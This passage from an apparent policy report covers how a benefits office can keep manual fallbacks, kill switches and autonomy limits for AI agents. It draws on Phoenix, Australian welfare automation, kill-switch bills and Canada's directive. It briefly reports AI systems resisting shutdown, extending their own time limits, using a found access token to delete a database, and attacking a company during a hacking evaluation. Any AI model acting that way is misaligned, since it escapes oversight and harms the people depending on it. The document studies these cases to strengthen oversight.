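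Canada's fallback was weak because the government had removed the people needed to run it, whereas Queensland's officials doubted the older process itself. In both cases, officials compared the new system's known defects with a possible collapse of the old one and decided that launching was safer. That judgement had some basis, since a payroll that stops altogether is worse than one with errors. But it becomes hard to avoid once an office has let the old system decay, so the office should pay for maintenance before anyone sets a launch date.

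Queensland had a comprehensive recovery plan within four months, while Canada still lacked proper governance of its repairs after 16 months, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada. Even so, Queensland's recovery took more than 1,000 staff and contractors and over C$1.2 billion, and the state was still dealing with the consequences in 2017, when the Canadian auditors wrote their report. Managing the recovery well helped, but it was a poor substitute for being able to go back to the old system.

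### How skills disappear

Keeping the staff may not be enough to preserve a manual fallback if they stop doing the work. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice people need to do the work themselves when it fails. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over in an emergency. Emergencies demand more skill than routine operation, yet the operator now gets less practice.

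Bainbridge added that the first generation of operators can conceal the problem, because they learned the work by hand and rely on that knowledge for years. Their successors never acquire it. She also pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A manager whose benefits agent has run smoothly for three years would probably conclude that staff need less training.

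Evidence from medicine is consistent with this argument. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, in late 2021. The software highlights possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

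The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so such a quick decline is surprising and a reason for caution. The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may have changed at the same time. Doctors used to AI assistance may also have looked less carefully on days without it, and attention might recover faster than a lost skill. A missed adenoma is just as harmful to the patient either way, but an office planning a fallback needs to know whether staff require a reminder or months of retraining.

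In 2026, Shen and Tamkin, of the AI company Anthropic, reported a randomised trial that is relevant to Bainbridge's second generation, the workers who start after automation arrives. In the trial, 52 mostly junior programmers had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Caseworkers who join after the agent is introduced may likewise complete cases without learning how to decide them, though nobody has measured this in a benefits office.

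Phoenix gives a rough measure of how much capacity a public office loses when experienced staff leave. The Miramichi pay advisers each handled about 18% fewer files than their predecessors had on the same pre-Phoenix software. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada attributes this largely to a lack of training and experience, since few of the original advisers had moved to New Brunswick. Training new staff is also slow, and the Pay Centre employees who spoke to the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance wanted general training restored to 18 months after managers had cut it to 12. An office that dismisses its caseworkers therefore cannot hire and train replacements in time for an emergency.

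Leaving some ordinary cases to people is one way to maintain their skills. If the benefits office withheld a random 5% of its 1,000 daily cases from the agent, caseworkers would decide 50 by hand, a full day's work for two and a half people. Spread across 50 employees who otherwise answer phones or handle appeals, that is one case each. The agent could process the same cases without acting on them, and any disagreement would show staff either an error by the agent or a gap in their own knowledge. Caseworkers should not see the agent's answer before deciding, because they would then be practising how to approve decisions instead of how to make them.

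### The objection that people are slow and make mistakes too

Manual work can be bad, and the system that Phoenix replaced had its own problems. Lemay told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates that overtime pay used to take eight to 12 weeks to reach an employee's bank account. Staff had added more than 1,000 workarounds and patches to the software over the years, and a failure in 2003 affected the pay of 4,000 people. Many of the experts who understood the software were close to retirement, so the government would have been losing its fallback even if it had kept the old system.

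People also caused many of the later errors. Roughly two-thirds of the errors in the auditors' 2024–25 sample came from data entry, and the rest came from delays in processing changes. Public Services and Procurement Canada attributes about 70% of overpayments to changes entered or processed late. A manual fallback will add more errors if tired staff have to type figures into an unfamiliar form.

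All this is a good reason to automate payroll, but a weaker reason to remove the manual process. A fallback can be worse than the automated system on a normal day, as long as it is better than that system when it makes errors, and better than having nobody run payroll when it is off. Slow overtime payments were a nuisance, but someone who goes months without a salary could lose their home.

Cost is the more serious difficulty, because a government can't afford to keep a complete second workforce on standby for every system it runs. For Phoenix, however, the choice was mostly about when to cut the advisers. Keeping the 1,200 adviser posts for one more year would have cost roughly the C$70 million the government hoped to save annually. That seems cheap compared with the C$540 million the government expected in 2017 to spend on repairs over three years, an estimate the auditors already considered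 too low. A year might not have been long enough, but officials could have used it to run both systems and decide from the evidence when the advisers could go.

### What a partial fallback can cover

An office that cannot do all the work by hand can still do the most urgent part. In July 2016 Lemay's department sorted its cases into three groups. People who had received no pay came first, followed by those going on leave or leaving their jobs, and then the 80,000 who had their regular salary but were missing supplements. The first group had only 720 known cases the week before, and the department paid 486 of them on the next payday. The ten remaining caseworkers at the benefits office can handle only a fifth of the daily cases, but with the same approach they could protect the families who would otherwise have no income.

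A provisional payment can cover many of the other cases. It takes much less work than a correct decision because staff can send the money before they settle the case. In *Message to Government of Canada employees about pay* (Lemay, 2016), the deputy minister advises public servants in financial hardship to ask their managers for a salary advance. Correctional Service Canada was later issuing about 100 emergency advances and priority payments every pay period.

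At the benefits office, the simplest rule would be to keep paying the previous amount while somebody checks a proposed cut. Suppose the agent proposes lowering 400 weekly payments from £120 to £90, and half of those cuts are correct. Paying everyone £120 for four more weeks would overpay 200 families by £30 a week, or £24,000 in total, but it would prevent the other 200 families from losing £120 each over weeks when they might have rent due. One caseworker could check all 400 cases in that time by reviewing 20 each working day.

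Canada's experience also shows that provisional payments can cause trouble later. Some employees were asking for emergency advances while the government was demanding that they repay overpayments. Under the tax rules at the time, an employee who repaid an overpayment in a later tax year had to return the gross amount, including tax they had never received, and wait to get the difference back. An office should therefore decide before an emergency whether it will recover provisional payments, and over how long. Writing off small sums may cost less than collecting them.

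A provisional payment works only if the office can work out a reasonable amount to pay. A new claimant has no previous payment, so staff would need a standard sum and a quick check that the person exists and probably qualifies. The method doesn't suit decisions that aren't about money, such as whether an older person may move into a care home. It also becomes harder to defend as overpayments grow. A partial fallback gives the office time, but the office still needs enough trained staff to decide the cases before that time runs out.

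## Kill switches: who can stop a system, and what stopping leaves undone

Trained caseworkers can take over from the benefits agent only after somebody has stopped it. To stop it, somebody has to detect the errors, somebody with the authority to halt the work has to decide to do so, and the kill switch has to work. Staff then have to confirm that the agent has stopped and deal with the cases it left half finished.

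An agent keeps working while people notice a problem and decide what to do. Suppose it wrongly cuts 20 families' payments an hour. Staff take 12 hours to notice and another eight to get a manager's decision, and revoking the agent's access takes three minutes. By then it has cut about 400 payments, only one of them in the last three minutes. Noticing in half the time would protect 120 families, while a faster switch would protect one at most.

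### Ten months from warning to pause

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises jobseekers who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job searches. Repeated failures move a person into a penalty zone, where the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two. A third cancels the payment, so the person gets nothing for four weeks and then has to reapply. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the computer system kept cancelling payments automatically after the law changed.

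Before April 2022, the law required the payment to be cancelled if an official found no reasonable excuse for the third failure. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so the official also had to decide whether cancelling was appropriate. Cancelling might not be appropriate for somebody who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. Nobody changed the software, so it still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. Officials did not consider whether cancelling was appropriate either. By July 2024, 964 people had lost their payments this way.

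The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which was responsible for the policy, believed the new wording would only bring the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. Services Australia, which makes the payments, asked what removing "must" would mean, but accepted the department's answer that nothing would change. The agencies' quality checks were unlikely to catch the fault because both agencies assumed the automation was lawful. External lawyers eventually noticed it while advising the department on something else.

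| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | The law changes and the software does not |
| September 2023 | External lawyers raise the problem |
| March 2024 | The department receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | The department's secretary, its most senior official, pauses the cancellations |
| September 2024 | The lawyers finalise their advice |
| November 2024 | The department tells the Ombudsman |

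The technical part of the stop seems to have been easy, since the pause took effect on the day the secretary ordered it. The department had spent the previous ten months consulting. It took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, and weeks or months passed between later steps. The Ombudsman thought it unclear whether the department should have acted on the first warning, but found that the draft advice gave it enough certainty to pause well before July. The final advice arrived two months after the pause, so the department did not need it to act. Robodebt's officials had also let that scheme continue while legal advice remained in draft.

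If the 964 cancellations were spread evenly over the period, about 36 people a month lost their payments. Roughly 350 of the cancellations would then have come after the first warning, and more than 100 after the draft advice. An early pause would have been cheap. At the lowest rate the Ombudsman quotes, for a jobseeker with a partner, four weeks' payment is about A$1,430. Letting 36 people a month keep that money would have cost the government around A$50,000 a month, even if every cancellation had turned out to be lawful. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had in effect passed the risk to jobseekers.

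The pause was also too narrow. It covered only one legal power, and another 45 people automatically lost their payments under a different one, which applied to people who failed to get back in touch within four weeks. The department paused that power in late September 2024 and two more kinds of penalty in March 2025. Three months later, a review by the consultancy Deloitte could not assure the integrity of any decisions the system produced.

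None of these pauses gave anyone their money back. When it responded to the August 2025 report, the department was still reviewing each cancellation and arranging compensation. It had not publicly announced the pause in July 2024, so for months the people it had wrongly penalised had little reason to suspect they could challenge the decision.

Restarting such a system safely is also hard, because a repair can introduce new errors. The department had earlier fixed two faults that kept people in the penalty zone too long. Those repairs caused a third fault, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. The Ombudsman recommended that cancellations not resume until the department had fixed the errors and had processes to keep decisions lawful. His second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined the compensation and the oversight of the private providers that make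 some of the decisions. The department accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025). The Point (2026) reported that the government then set aside A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers to consider each person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment.

### From a single permission to a data centre

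An agent depends on permissions, software, a model, a network and computer chips, and people can interrupt it at any of these levels. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that each level has narrow and broad stops. Each level also has an owner, the person or company with technical control, who may be neither the developer nor the user. The table applies this to the benefits office. The network and hardware examples come from the guide, and the others are illustrative.

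| Level | Who can act | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The office | Withdraw the agent's right to lower payments | Withdraw all its access to the office's systems |
| Agent software | The office or its supplier | End one task | End every running copy of the agent |
| Model | The company that runs the model | Suspend one customer's account | Withdraw the model from everyone |
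| Network | A network operator | Block one internet address | Cut connections between many addresses |
| Hardware | The data centre's operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole data centre |

The office can use the first level, withdrawing the agent's permissions, without asking anyone, and usually should begin there. But this stops only what the agent does with those permissions. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for instance, used an access token it had found by itself, so removing the permissions its owners had knowingly given it would not have stopped it. They would have had to end the agent's process or cancel the token, which they didn't know it had.

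No manager could have stepped in before that deletion was over. For errors that build up over minutes or hours, an automatic limit can halt the agent before anyone notices a problem. If the benefits agent normally lowers five payments an hour, the payment system could refuse further reductions after the twentieth in an hour and alert a caseworker. This would stop a sudden run of 400 cuts after the first 20, but would miss a fault that wrongly cut three payments an hour for a month. The limit also has to be built into the payment system rather than written into the agent's instructions.

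Feldgoise and colleagues explain that different incidents call for different stops. If a person misuses a company's model, the company can block their address or account. If an agent has escaped from a contained environment without its operator's knowledge, several owners may have to take broader action together. Before anyone orders a stop, they need to know where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. The benefits office can settle most of this in advance by keeping an up-to-date list of the agent's credentials and an out-of-hours number for its supplier.

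### Narrow and broad stops

Suppose staff suspect that the agent is misreading tax records. They could withdraw only its permission to lower existing payments, which would let new claims continue. But if the agent also misreads the records for new claims, it will keep underpaying people. Halting it completely would prevent that, but would delay 1,000 cases a day.

A rough calculation can help staff choose between a narrow stop and a complete halt. Suppose they estimate the harm from a day's delay at £5 a case, or £5,000 in total, and the harm from another day of undetected errors at £20,000. The narrow stop does less expected harm if the chance that it misses part of the fault is below 25% (£5,000 ÷ £20,000). Staff will rarely know that chance on the first day. If the agent might also be emailing medical details to the wrong people, the estimate for undetected errors should be much higher,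 and even a small chance of missing the fault would justify a complete halt.

Delay also does more harm the longer it lasts. Few claimants suffer if their case waits for an afternoon, but many do after a month. It therefore makes sense for a benefits office to halt everything first and restore each function once staff have checked it. The Australian department did the reverse, starting with a narrow pause and widening it three times over eight months. For an ambulance dispatch service, where a few minutes' delay can kill someone, a complete halt is dangerous from the start unless people can take over at once.

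A stop can also affect more people than the order behind it covers. *The Captured Exception*, a critical essay by Harmonious Discourse, reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign national could have access to two of its newest models. The company saw no way to comply except to switch off both models for everyone. If that account is right, customers outside the order's scope lost the service because the available switch could not cut off foreign nationals alone.

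### What remains after a stop

Stopping an agent prevents its next action, but a £90 entry it has made in the ledger stays there until somebody reverses it, and a letter it has sent will still arrive. Other systems may also carry on its work. If the agent has passed a file of payments to the bank or a batch of letters to a printing contractor, staff also have to contact the bank or contractor.

After a stop, the cases that the agent has half finished need attention first. For example, when a claimant's partner moves out, the agent must close their joint claim and open a new one in her name. If staff halt the agent between the two steps, she has no claim, which is worse for her than if the agent had finished or never started. A database transaction would prevent this, but only if both claims are in the same database.

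Staff could let the agent finish its open cases and accept no new ones. This avoids stranding claimants, but it is a bad idea if the fault is in how the agent decides cases. After an immediate halt, a caseworker has to complete or reverse each open case by hand. To make this possible, the office needs a list of open cases and completed steps that it can read while the agent is off.

Restarting an agent is also risky. If the agent sent a payment but halted before recording it, it may send the same payment again when it resumes. Programmers prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and having the payment system reject any number it has already processed.

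A stop can also hurt people whose cases the agent never touched, depending on what happens by default when the system is off. Pausing cancellations in Australia meant that jobseekers kept being paid, so the pause was safe for them. Halting the benefits agent would be much less safe if it had to approve every payment. The office could avoid this by having the payment system keep paying the last approved amount whenever the agent is off.

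### Learning from interruptions

A system that learns from experience may learn to avoid interruptions. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong examined this problem for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to choose those that earn more reward.

Suppose an agent can take work from two queues, earning ten points for each case from queue A and six for each case from queue B. Staff interrupt the agent half the time when it works on queue A, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work, and an interrupted case earns nothing. An agent that averages the points it actually receives will value queue A at five points per case and switch to queue B. It has learned to avoid interruption, although nobody intended that.

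Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. They proved that Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property. It values a situation by the best action available there, whatever action the agent was forced to take, so it would still value queue A at ten points. Sarsa, another standard method, learns from the action that followed and drifts towards queue B, but a small change fixes this. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that even an idealised agent, far more capable than any real one, could be made safely interruptible in a wide class of predictable environments.

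These results show that learning from reward doesn't inevitably make an agent resist interruption. They apply to agents that meet specific mathematical conditions, including enough exploration, and describe what those agents learn in the long run. The proofs don't cover language models, because they learn mostly from text, including a great deal about shutting down AI. Semafor reports that models have already tried to resist being switched off. An office should therefore keep the switch out of the agent's reach, even if the supplier has trained the agent to accept interruption.

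A safely interruptible agent does not learn from being interrupted, so it will do the same thing again once it resumes. If staff halt the benefits agent after 400 wrong cuts and restart it unchanged, it may well cut a 401st payment wrongly.

### Who could order a stop in the United States

The June order to Anthropic rested on export control law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI (the most advanced models) but no coherent framework for deciding when to use it or by what standard. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would create more specific powers.

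The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored it, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). After a covered incident, it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop or restrict a system, once the Secretary had consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to be able to stop the model from running, suspend particular accounts, end all users' access and shut the system down.

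By default, the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Any of the following would count as an incident if it happened outside structured testing:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
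- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Its developer or operator loses control, in the sense that the system pursues a goal they did not intend.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its operating data, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance itself, for instance through an audit or inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours or go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

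The bill provides more for confirming a shutdown than for repairing the harm a system has done. The preserved data would help investigators, but the bill would not require anyone to reverse what the system did before it stopped. Organisations that depend on a model would be entitled to notice only as far as practicable, and only the company could appeal. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions the resulting concern about business continuity. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

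The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. Feldgoise and colleagues also cite a Senate bill, S. 5417, and in mid-November still described the kill-switch requirement as a proposal. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

California has moved faster but has no shutdown power yet either. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill-switch requirement in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, only asked officials to advise on a kill switch, though it is sometimes described as a kill-switch order. They had until 16 November to report on whether it was feasible to require one for frontier models, with ongoing verification by an independent organisation that it works.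 These checks would happen before an emergency, unlike the federal audit, which would follow an order.

The officials recommended that companies have verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for laws not yet passed. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, also wants "real shutdown authority" in law (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026). The decision will probably fall to Becerra and the legislature due to be sworn in on 7 December.

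Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare) that it remains dangerously unclear who would use these switches, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. The House bill is clear about who would use them, but it lets the Secretary choose between suspending one account and shutting down a whole model, provided the action is proportionate.

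Their third doubt seems the most serious. The bill's definition of lost control sets no minimum level of harm and includes a system that alters operational rules without authorisation. An agent that extends its own time limit, as Sakana AI's research system tried to do, could qualify if the model were large enough. But the exclusion for testing could leave out serious incidents. According to Semafor, OpenAI disclosed shortly before the bill's introduction that its models had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. The attack reached a real company, but a lawyer could argue that it happened within a structured test.

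Government orders would also come too late for most errors in a public office. Under the bill, a company would have up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and an error in a few hundred benefit payments would probably not count as an incident. The benefits office itself would have to find the error and stop the agent.

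## Rules that set how much autonomy an agent receives

An agent has usually done some harm by the time anyone stops it, so the benefits office should decide beforehand what its agent may do alone. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a general reason to base such decisions on reversibility. They considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knew how much people would come to value it. Development is permanent, but leaving the area wild allows development later. They showed that someone who expects to learn more later should demand a higher return before making the permanent choice, even if they are indifferent to risk.

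### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Suppose a tax record suggests that a claimant has found a job, and there is a 70% chance that the record is right. Closing her claim would save £1,000 if the record is right, but cause her £2,000 of irreversible harm if it is wrong. On average, closing the claim today is worth £100 (0.7 × £1,000 − 0.3 × £2,000), which seems better than leaving it open permanently.

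The office could also keep paying her for a month while it asks the employer for payslips. The month costs £120 if she has no right to the money. If the payslips arrive and settle the question, the office closes the claim only when it should, so waiting is worth £616 (0.7 × £880). If nothing arrives, the office has to close the claim on the old evidence, and closing it then is worth only £16. Arrow and Fisher called the £600 difference, the gain from being able to use new evidence, a quasi-option value. In this example, waiting is better than closing the claim today if the payslips have more than a 14% chance of arriving.

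Closing a claim today is sometimes better than waiting for certain proof. If the record were 95% likely to be right, closing the claim today would be worth £850, compared with £836 for waiting. But this comparison depends on the 95% being right, and an agent's stated confidence may not be accurate.

The extra value of being able to change course also depends on somebody looking for the evidence and acting on it. Robodebt's officials continued averaging income despite years of tribunal decisions against it, so the ability to change course was worth very little. Doing nothing is not always the reversible choice. A new claimant with no income may lose her home while the office waits for payslips, so a provisional payment keeps more choices open than a delay does.

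### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has made reversibility part of a binding rule. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts automated decision systems into four levels by the effects of their decisions. A scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, determines each system's level.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Who may decide | Continuity plan |
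|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system alone | Not required |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The system alone | Not required |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision | Required |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision | Required |

Under the 2023 text, a level III system also needed approval from the department's most senior official before it could operate, and a level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

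The continuity plan is the directive's closest equivalent to manual fallback, but it applies only when the system is unavailable. A department could therefore comply and still have no plan for a system that, like Phoenix, keeps running but pays people the wrong amounts.

The government amended the directive in June 2025. Systems that departments had developed or bought before 24 June 2025 had to comply by 24 June 2026, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*. The directive keeps its four levels, and higher levels still require more human involvement. Departments must now approve each updated assessment as well as review it.

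The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed two changes that would matter for agents. The first would still let systems at levels I and II decide alone, but staff would take part in quality assurance and be able to override decisions, so a caseworker who saw a wrong payment could correct it. The second would drop the continuity plans. The amended directive seems to have kept them, because the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which follows the amended text's numbering, still lists continuity strategies and contingency plans for levels 3 and 4.

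Canada's directive has no separate rules for agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the directive may still cover them because they can replace an official's judgement. The Government of Canada also applies it to live pilots if the results affect real clients, so a department can't avoid it by calling an agent a pilot.

The directive still does not cover some important systems. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own legislation, although the Dutch and British cases both involved tax authorities. The directive also excludes systems from before April 2020, such as Phoenix, which dates from 2016, unless a department modifies them significantly.

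### How the score works

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risk. If the department earns at least 80% of those 77 points, it may deduct 15% from its risk score.

Suppose the benefits agent scores 90 of 169 points for risk, or 53%, which puts it at level III. If the office earns at least 62 of the 77 points for mitigation, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is level II. Under the 2023 terms, a person would then no longer have to make the final decision, and the office would no longer need a continuity plan.

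The same thing happens to any system with a risk score between 87 and 99. This large change depends on one threshold, since an office with 61 points for mitigation gets no deduction. There is a case for some reward, because departments would otherwise have less reason to invest in safeguards before launch. But the mitigation questions cover matters such as consultation, data quality, privacy and audit trails. An office could use good records to avoid the requirement for a continuity plan, although records don't help anyone do the work when the agent is off.

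Reversibility has little influence on the total score. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes one question about it, with four answers from "reversible" to "irreversible", and another about how long the effects last. The 20 questions about impact are together worth 52 points, an average of 2.6 each. Even if the reversibility question were worth four points, the best and worst answers would differ by at most 2.4% of the total. An irreversible decision could easily end up at level II if the system used simple data and did well on the other questions.

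Two more questions cover whether a non-automated alternative is available during a long outage and whether the project will have major effects on staff numbers or roles. Both would have been good questions to ask about Phoenix, but a bad answer to either doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

The Canadian instructions tell a department that doesn't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never considered whether its decisions are reversible would therefore get the same points as one that can reverse them. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme for agents is safer because it treats any unclassified tool as irreversible. The Canadian instruction could also prevent outside experts from catching the mistake, because they are only required to check the answers at level II and above, and a system with enough unknowns may land at level I.

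One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers software that helps to prioritise work on Employment Insurance claims. The software received 30 points under an older version of the scoring and was rated level I, so its decisions needed no direct human involvement. That may be reasonable for software that mostly changes the order of the queue, though waiting longer for unemployment benefit does harm the people at the back.

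### Should other answers offset irreversibility?

A total score is simple, makes departments consider many kinds of risk, and prevents a single careless answer from deciding the result. Almost every decision has some irreversible effect on somebody. If one such effect automatically meant level IV, the Treasury Board would have to approve systems for routine permits.

The points measure things that can't substitute for one another. Using data from a single source makes an error less likely, but it doesn't make an eviction any easier to undo. Adding the two together makes sense only if the office wants an overall impression of risk. The level is supposed to determine specific safeguards, so the office needs to know which risk is high.

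The government could keep the total score and add a minimum level. A system whose decisions are hard to reverse would be rated at least level III, regardless of the other answers or the strength of its mitigation. The benefits agent with 90 points would then stay at level III if closing a claim counted as hard to reverse. However, a minimum would give officials a stronger motive to tick "likely reversible". Robodebt's planners could plausibly have ticked it, because the government could always refund a debt. The question would have to be about whether decisions can be reversed in practice, and an outside reviewer should check the answer at every level, including level I.

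### A ceiling for each action

The Canadian level applies to a whole system, but an agent's actions differ greatly in how they can affect people. A single level is therefore either too strict for reading a file or too lax for closing a claim. Canada's own guide on agents instead sets a ceiling for each kind of action.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five criteria for such ceilings, along with five levels of autonomy. The article is about software security, but the criteria carry over to a benefits office:

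- Consequence: how much harm would a mistake do?
- Reversibility: could staff undo the mistake, and how soon?
- Time-criticality: what would it cost to wait for a person?
- Verifiability: can somebody check the action quickly and reliably?
- Adversarial exposure: could an outsider be trying to manipulate the agent?

Time-critical tasks can favour more autonomy, which a rule based only on reversibility would miss. Ghanem points to the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 security flaws planted in software. Requiring a person's approval at every step would rule out this kind of work, and attackers can act while a defender waits for approval.

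The table applies the five criteria to five actions of the benefits agent. The ceilings are illustrative. The codes are Waghmare and Sufi's classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible).

| Action | What matters most | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Changes nothing (R0), but the file may contain instructions that an outsider planted | The agent acts alone, within the case it is working on |
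| Draft a letter | Staff can restore the earlier text (R1) | The agent acts alone |
| Send the letter | Nobody can make the recipient forget it (R4), but a routine reminder does little harm | The agent acts alone if the wording is fixed; otherwise a caseworker approves |
| Suspend a payment | The ledger is easy to correct, but a missed rent payment is not (R3) | A caseworker approves, and the payments continue until then |
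| Close a claim | The claimant may have to reapply and go without income for weeks (R3 or worse) | A caseworker decides from the evidence, and the agent only gathers it |

A caseworker who approves a suspension sees the agent's proposal and looks for a reason to refuse it. Closing a claim is the caseworker's own decision, so they should read the evidence and reach a view before seeing what the agent would do.

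The office shouldn't rely on reversibility alone to decide how much autonomy an agent gets. A letter reminding someone to bring a passport to an appointment is as irreversible as one that discloses a medical condition, but hardly anybody would want a caseworker to approve every reminder. The reminder's low consequence justifies a higher autonomy ceiling, provided the agent can't alter the wording. Otherwise, the office can't be sure that the letter is a reminder.

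The right ceiling can also change with the circumstances. If a thief breaks into a claimant's online account and changes her bank details an hour before payday, the money will be gone before a caseworker can respond. It would be sensible to let the agent hold that payment for a day and alert both the caseworker and the claimant. The agent would make the same tool call to suspend a payment over a doubtful tax record, but here it should be free to act without waiting for a caseworker. The payment system should check for itself that the bank details have just changed before it grants this exception, because otherwise the agent could raise its own ceiling by reporting suspected fraud.

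Ceilings also have two gaps. First, an action with no outside effect may still settle the outcome. If the agent drafts a letter refusing a claim and a caseworker signs whatever arrives, the agent has in effect made the decision. Second, harm accumulates, and 400 suspensions can do far more harm than is apparent from judging each one separately. Limiting the number of suspensions per hour helps, but the office also has to rate the decision as a whole, as Canada does. The two kinds of rule can work together. A level III rating for the system would require a person to close each claim, and the ceilings would cover the earlier steps.

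### What human approval adds

Both kinds of rule require a person to be involved at the dangerous moments. Michigan's unemployment agency provides some unusually direct evidence of how much that helps. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its software, MiDAS, looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, and in many cases it issued a fraud finding without any official's involvement. Like Robodebt, it sometimes relied on income averaging. Accused claimants had to repay the benefits and could owe a penalty of four times that amount.

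The agency later reviewed 62,784 of these findings. Of the 40,195 that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 with some human involvement. An earlier, smaller review had put the error rate for the software-only findings at 93%.

The lower figure is still terrible, since nearly 10,000 people were falsely found to have committed fraud after an official had been involved in their case. The comparison may also overstate how much the officials helped, because nobody assigned the cases at random. Cases that reached a person may have differed from the start, for instance because the claimant had replied to the agency's questions. And "some human involvement" could mean anything from a careful investigation to a few clicks. People may have halved the error rate, or they may have had much less effect.

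Officials may have missed so many errors partly because they worked from the same data as the software. Ghanem describes the general problem with a formula for errors that get past a check. It was written for AI models that review one another's code, but it applies to a human approver too:

Share of cases with an undetected error = (average error rate × average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the agent tends to make errors in the same cases where the approver tends to miss them. Suppose the benefits agent makes 8 errors in 800 simple cases and 40 errors in 200 difficult ones, and the approver misses 10% of errors in simple cases and 70% in difficult ones. If the office tested the approver by planting errors at random across all 1,000 cases, it would measure a miss rate of 22% and expect about 11 of the agent's 48 errors to get through. About 29 would actually get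 through, because most of the agent's errors are in the difficult cases.

Ghanem calls the ratio of these two numbers, here about 2.7, the coincident-failure ratio. A ratio of one would mean the approver's misses were independent of the agent's errors. An office can estimate the ratio, so it is more useful than a general warning about careless approvers. It is likely to rise if approvers read the agent's conclusion before forming their own view. Ghanem adds that a different kind of check, such as a program that compares dates, can restore independence for the errors it covers. In a benefits office, that program might well catch more wrong income periods than a second caseworker.

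### The case against relying on an approver

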